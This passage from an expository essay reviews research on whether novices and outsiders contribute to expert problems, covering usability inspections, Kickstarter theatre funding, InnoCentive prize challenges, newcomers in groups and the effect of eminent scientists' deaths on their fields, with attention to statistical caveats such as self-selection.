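| Evaluators | Number of people | Average share of known faults each person found |
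|---|---|---|
| Novices (computer science students with no training in usability) | 31 | 22% |
| Usability specialists | 19 | 41% |
| Usability specialists who also knew telephone systems | 14 | 60% |

Each kind of expertise therefore helped a great deal. Novices could still be useful in numbers, because only one person needs to find a fault. If every novice had an independent 22% chance of finding each fault, three novices would together find about 53% of them, which is more than a single ordinary specialist would find. In practice they would find fewer, because they tend to notice the same obvious faults and miss the same subtle ones. Three ordinary specialists would find about 79% on the same assumption, so novices would be a good choice only if they were much cheaper or easier to recruit.

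These figures come from novices inspecting a system, which is different from watching novices try to use it. A customer who presses the wrong key three times shows the designer a fault without having to recognise or explain it. This feedback is like the feedback teachers get from test results, and it is useful because the customer does not know the system.

The quality of a play is more a matter of taste than the presence of an interface fault. In *Wisdom or Madness?*, Ethan Mollick and Ramana Nanda (2016) compared how the crowd and experts judged theatre projects that had sought money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding website. They asked a panel of national experts which projects they would fund. The experts and the crowd agreed significantly more often than chance would explain. When they disagreed, the crowd had usually funded a project that the experts would have rejected. On the measures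 Mollick and Nanda used, the projects that only the crowd liked later did about as well as those that both liked.

This is some of the best evidence that non-experts can fund good projects that experts would turn down. But the comparison covers only funded projects, so it can't show how the plays the crowd rejected would have done. The backers were also not a random sample of the public. They chose a play from many others, and may be regular theatregoers or friends of the cast. They are also the audience, so their wish to see a play is evidence that it will sell tickets. Patients have no similar advantage in judging whether a drug will work.

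### Problems that companies could not solve

Crowds can also propose solutions, which a company's own scientists can test. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied InnoCentive, a website where companies post scientific problems and offer prizes for solutions. The companies' own laboratories had already failed to solve most of these problems. The study covered 166 problems from 26 firms, with an average prize of about $30,000.

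| Stage | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Registered with InnoCentive | up to 80,000 |
| Opened the full description of at least one problem | 14,659 |
| Submitted a solution | 993 |
| Won a prize | 59 |

Companies judged that 49 of the 166 problems (30%) had been solved. That is a good result, given that some firms had spent years on these problems.

Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed everyone who had submitted a solution and analysed 320 complete replies, 39 of them from winners. Respondents rated whether the problem lay inside their field (1), at its boundary (4) or outside it (7). People who placed the problem further from their field were more likely to have won, with the odds rising 3.3% for each step on the scale, after adjustment for factors such as hours spent.

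People cite this finding more often than any other in favour of outsiders, but it is statistically fragile. The estimate for each step is significant only at the lenient 10% level. When Jeppesen and Lakhani left out people who had worked in teams, the link between distance and winning was no longer significant even at that level. The survey also had only 39 winners. People rated their own distance after learning whether they had won, so some winners may have remembered the problem as more foreign than it first seemed.

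The winning solutions are better evidence that distance can help. In one case, a company's specialists and outside consultants could not explain an abnormality in a research programme. A scientist with a doctorate in protein crystallography, the study of proteins' structure, solved the problem with methods that were routine in her field. In another, an aerospace physicist, the owner of a small agricultural business, a specialist in delivering drugs through the skin and an industrial scientist each won a prize for a different way of delivering a food-grade polymer. Each used an approach from their own background that was new to the company.

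### Self-selection and the size of the pool

The solvers chose which problems to work on. A physicist who reads a chemistry problem will usually skip it, and will submit a solution only if something in the problem looks familiar. Outsiders who submit can therefore look better than insiders who submit, even if outsiders are worse at such problems overall.

| | Chemists | Physicists |
|---|---|---|
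| Read the problem | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Submit a solution | 100 | 10 |
| Win a prize | 5 | 1 |
| Winners among people who submit | 5% | 10% |
| Winners among people who read | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Physicists who submit a solution are twice as likely to win as chemists who submit one, but chemists who read the problem are five times as likely to solve it as physicists who read it. Jeppesen and Lakhani adjusted statistically for the decision to submit, but they knew how distant a problem felt only to people who had submitted, so they could not count the distant readers who had given up. They recognised that their finding applies only to people who judge their own knowledge relevant, and suggested that success would eventually fall as distance increased.

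Self-selection may also explain Jeppesen and Lakhani's other main result. Of the survey respondents, 7 of the 32 women had won, compared with 32 of the 288 men. The researchers expected women to do well because their exclusion from the scientific establishment might give them a different view of its problems. But they also found that women who opened a problem were less likely than men to submit a solution, so those who did submit one may have been more certain that it worked.

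The companies also selected which problems to post. A laboratory normally posts a problem after its own scientists have failed to solve it, which removes the problems that standard methods can solve. An outsider's method therefore has a better chance on these problems than on ordinary work, which specialists would usually finish before she heard of it.

The size of the pool matters just as much. About 240 people on average opened each problem's full description. If each had an independent 1-in-500 chance of solving it, there would be about a 38% chance that at least one would succeed, close to the 30% that the companies achieved. A company that consulted a single outsider with the same 1-in-500 chance would almost certainly get no solution. InnoCentive works because it reaches many people cheaply and keeps only the best answers. The company also needs clear criteria for success, or it would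 spend more time sorting through bad ideas than it saved.

### Outsiders with doctorates

InnoCentive's solvers were outsiders, not novices. Of those who answered the survey, 65% had a doctorate and another 19% had some other advanced degree. They rated their distance from the problem at 2.9 out of 7 on average, so they generally did not feel far from it. Almost three-quarters of the winners had based their solution at least partly on one that they or someone else had already developed. People with fewer scientific interests were also somewhat more likely to win, which suggests that the winners knew one thing well and recognised a new use for it.

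The same is true of the historical example that opens Jeppesen and Lakhani's study. In 1714, the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a practical way to find a ship's longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, who advised the board that judged the entries, believed that only astronomy could provide one. John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker from Yorkshire, eventually solved the problem with an accurate clock. He was an outsider to astronomy but knew more about clocks than almost anyone alive.

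One person's broad expertise may serve a similar purpose. Nagle and Teodoridis (2020), in *Jack of all trades and master of knowledge*, found that researchers who had worked in varied areas were more likely than specialists of similar ability to make influential use of new knowledge from outside their field. The finding therefore supports breadth among capable researchers, not a lack of training.

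### Newcomers in groups

Solvers on InnoCentive mostly work alone, and a newcomer who joins an existing group might help in a different way. In *Old Wine in a New Bottle* (2005), Hoon-Seok Choi and Leigh Thompson asked small groups to think of ideas, then replaced a member of some groups with someone from another group. The groups with a new member then produced more ideas, and more kinds of idea, than groups that stayed together. In a second experiment, the newcomers also made the original members more creative. The newcomers had the same amount of training as the people they replaced, so the benefit came from the change of membership, not from ignorance. The groups also only had to produce ideas, not pick the right one.

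In *Is the Pain Worth the Gain?* (2009), Katherine Phillips, Katie Liljenquist and Margaret Neale had three members of the same American student society (a fraternity or sorority) discuss which suspect had committed a fictional murder. A few minutes later a fourth student joined them, either from the same society or from another. Groups joined by an outsider named the right suspect about 60% of the time, compared with 29% for groups joined by a fellow member.

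Phillips and colleagues found that the presence of newcomers from other societies changed how the original members behaved. The newcomers had read the same case as everyone else and did not need to contribute better ideas to have this effect. Students who agreed with an outsider against their own friends felt uncomfortable and tried harder to work out why their friends disagreed. Yet the groups with an outsider were less confident in their answers and thought they had worked together less well, so a manager who judged a newcomer's value by how smoothly the meeting went would draw the wrong conclusion.

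This mechanism can work even if the newcomer knows as much as the others and notices nothing they missed. It also seems to depend on social distance, so an untrained person from the same circle of friends might not have this effect. The students were all novices at solving murders, so the experiment can't show whether a stranger would make a panel of surgeons reason more carefully.

### After a leading scientist dies

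Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, wrote in 1962 that the people who invent a new paradigm have almost always been "either very young or very new to the field". A list of famous cases can't show that newcomers have an advantage, because it leaves out the newcomers who achieved nothing. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin (2019) studied newcomers more systematically in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They compared what happened in the specialities of 452 eminent life scientists who had died while still active in research with what happened in similar specialities whose leading scientist was still alive.

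After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published less in the speciality, while other scientists published about 8% more in it. These additional papers drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited, and many were by people new to the speciality. The timing of the deaths had little to do with the state of the science, so the comparison is much stronger evidence than a list of revolutionaries.

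Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a living leader. This partly supports Kuhn, because newcomers did contribute influential work once they entered the field. But it doesn't show that they succeeded because they lacked the field's established way of thinking. They may have had good ideas all along but stayed out because they expected a poor reception or thought the leader's group would beat them to the best results. Highly cited papers are also far more common than new paradigms, so few of these papers can have been revolutionary.

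The newcomers to these specialities were working scientists, often from neighbouring parts of the life sciences, who could already run experiments and publish the results. Their success therefore supports making it easier for scientists to change fields. Finding out whether untrained people could contribute would require a record of their attempts, including the failed ones.
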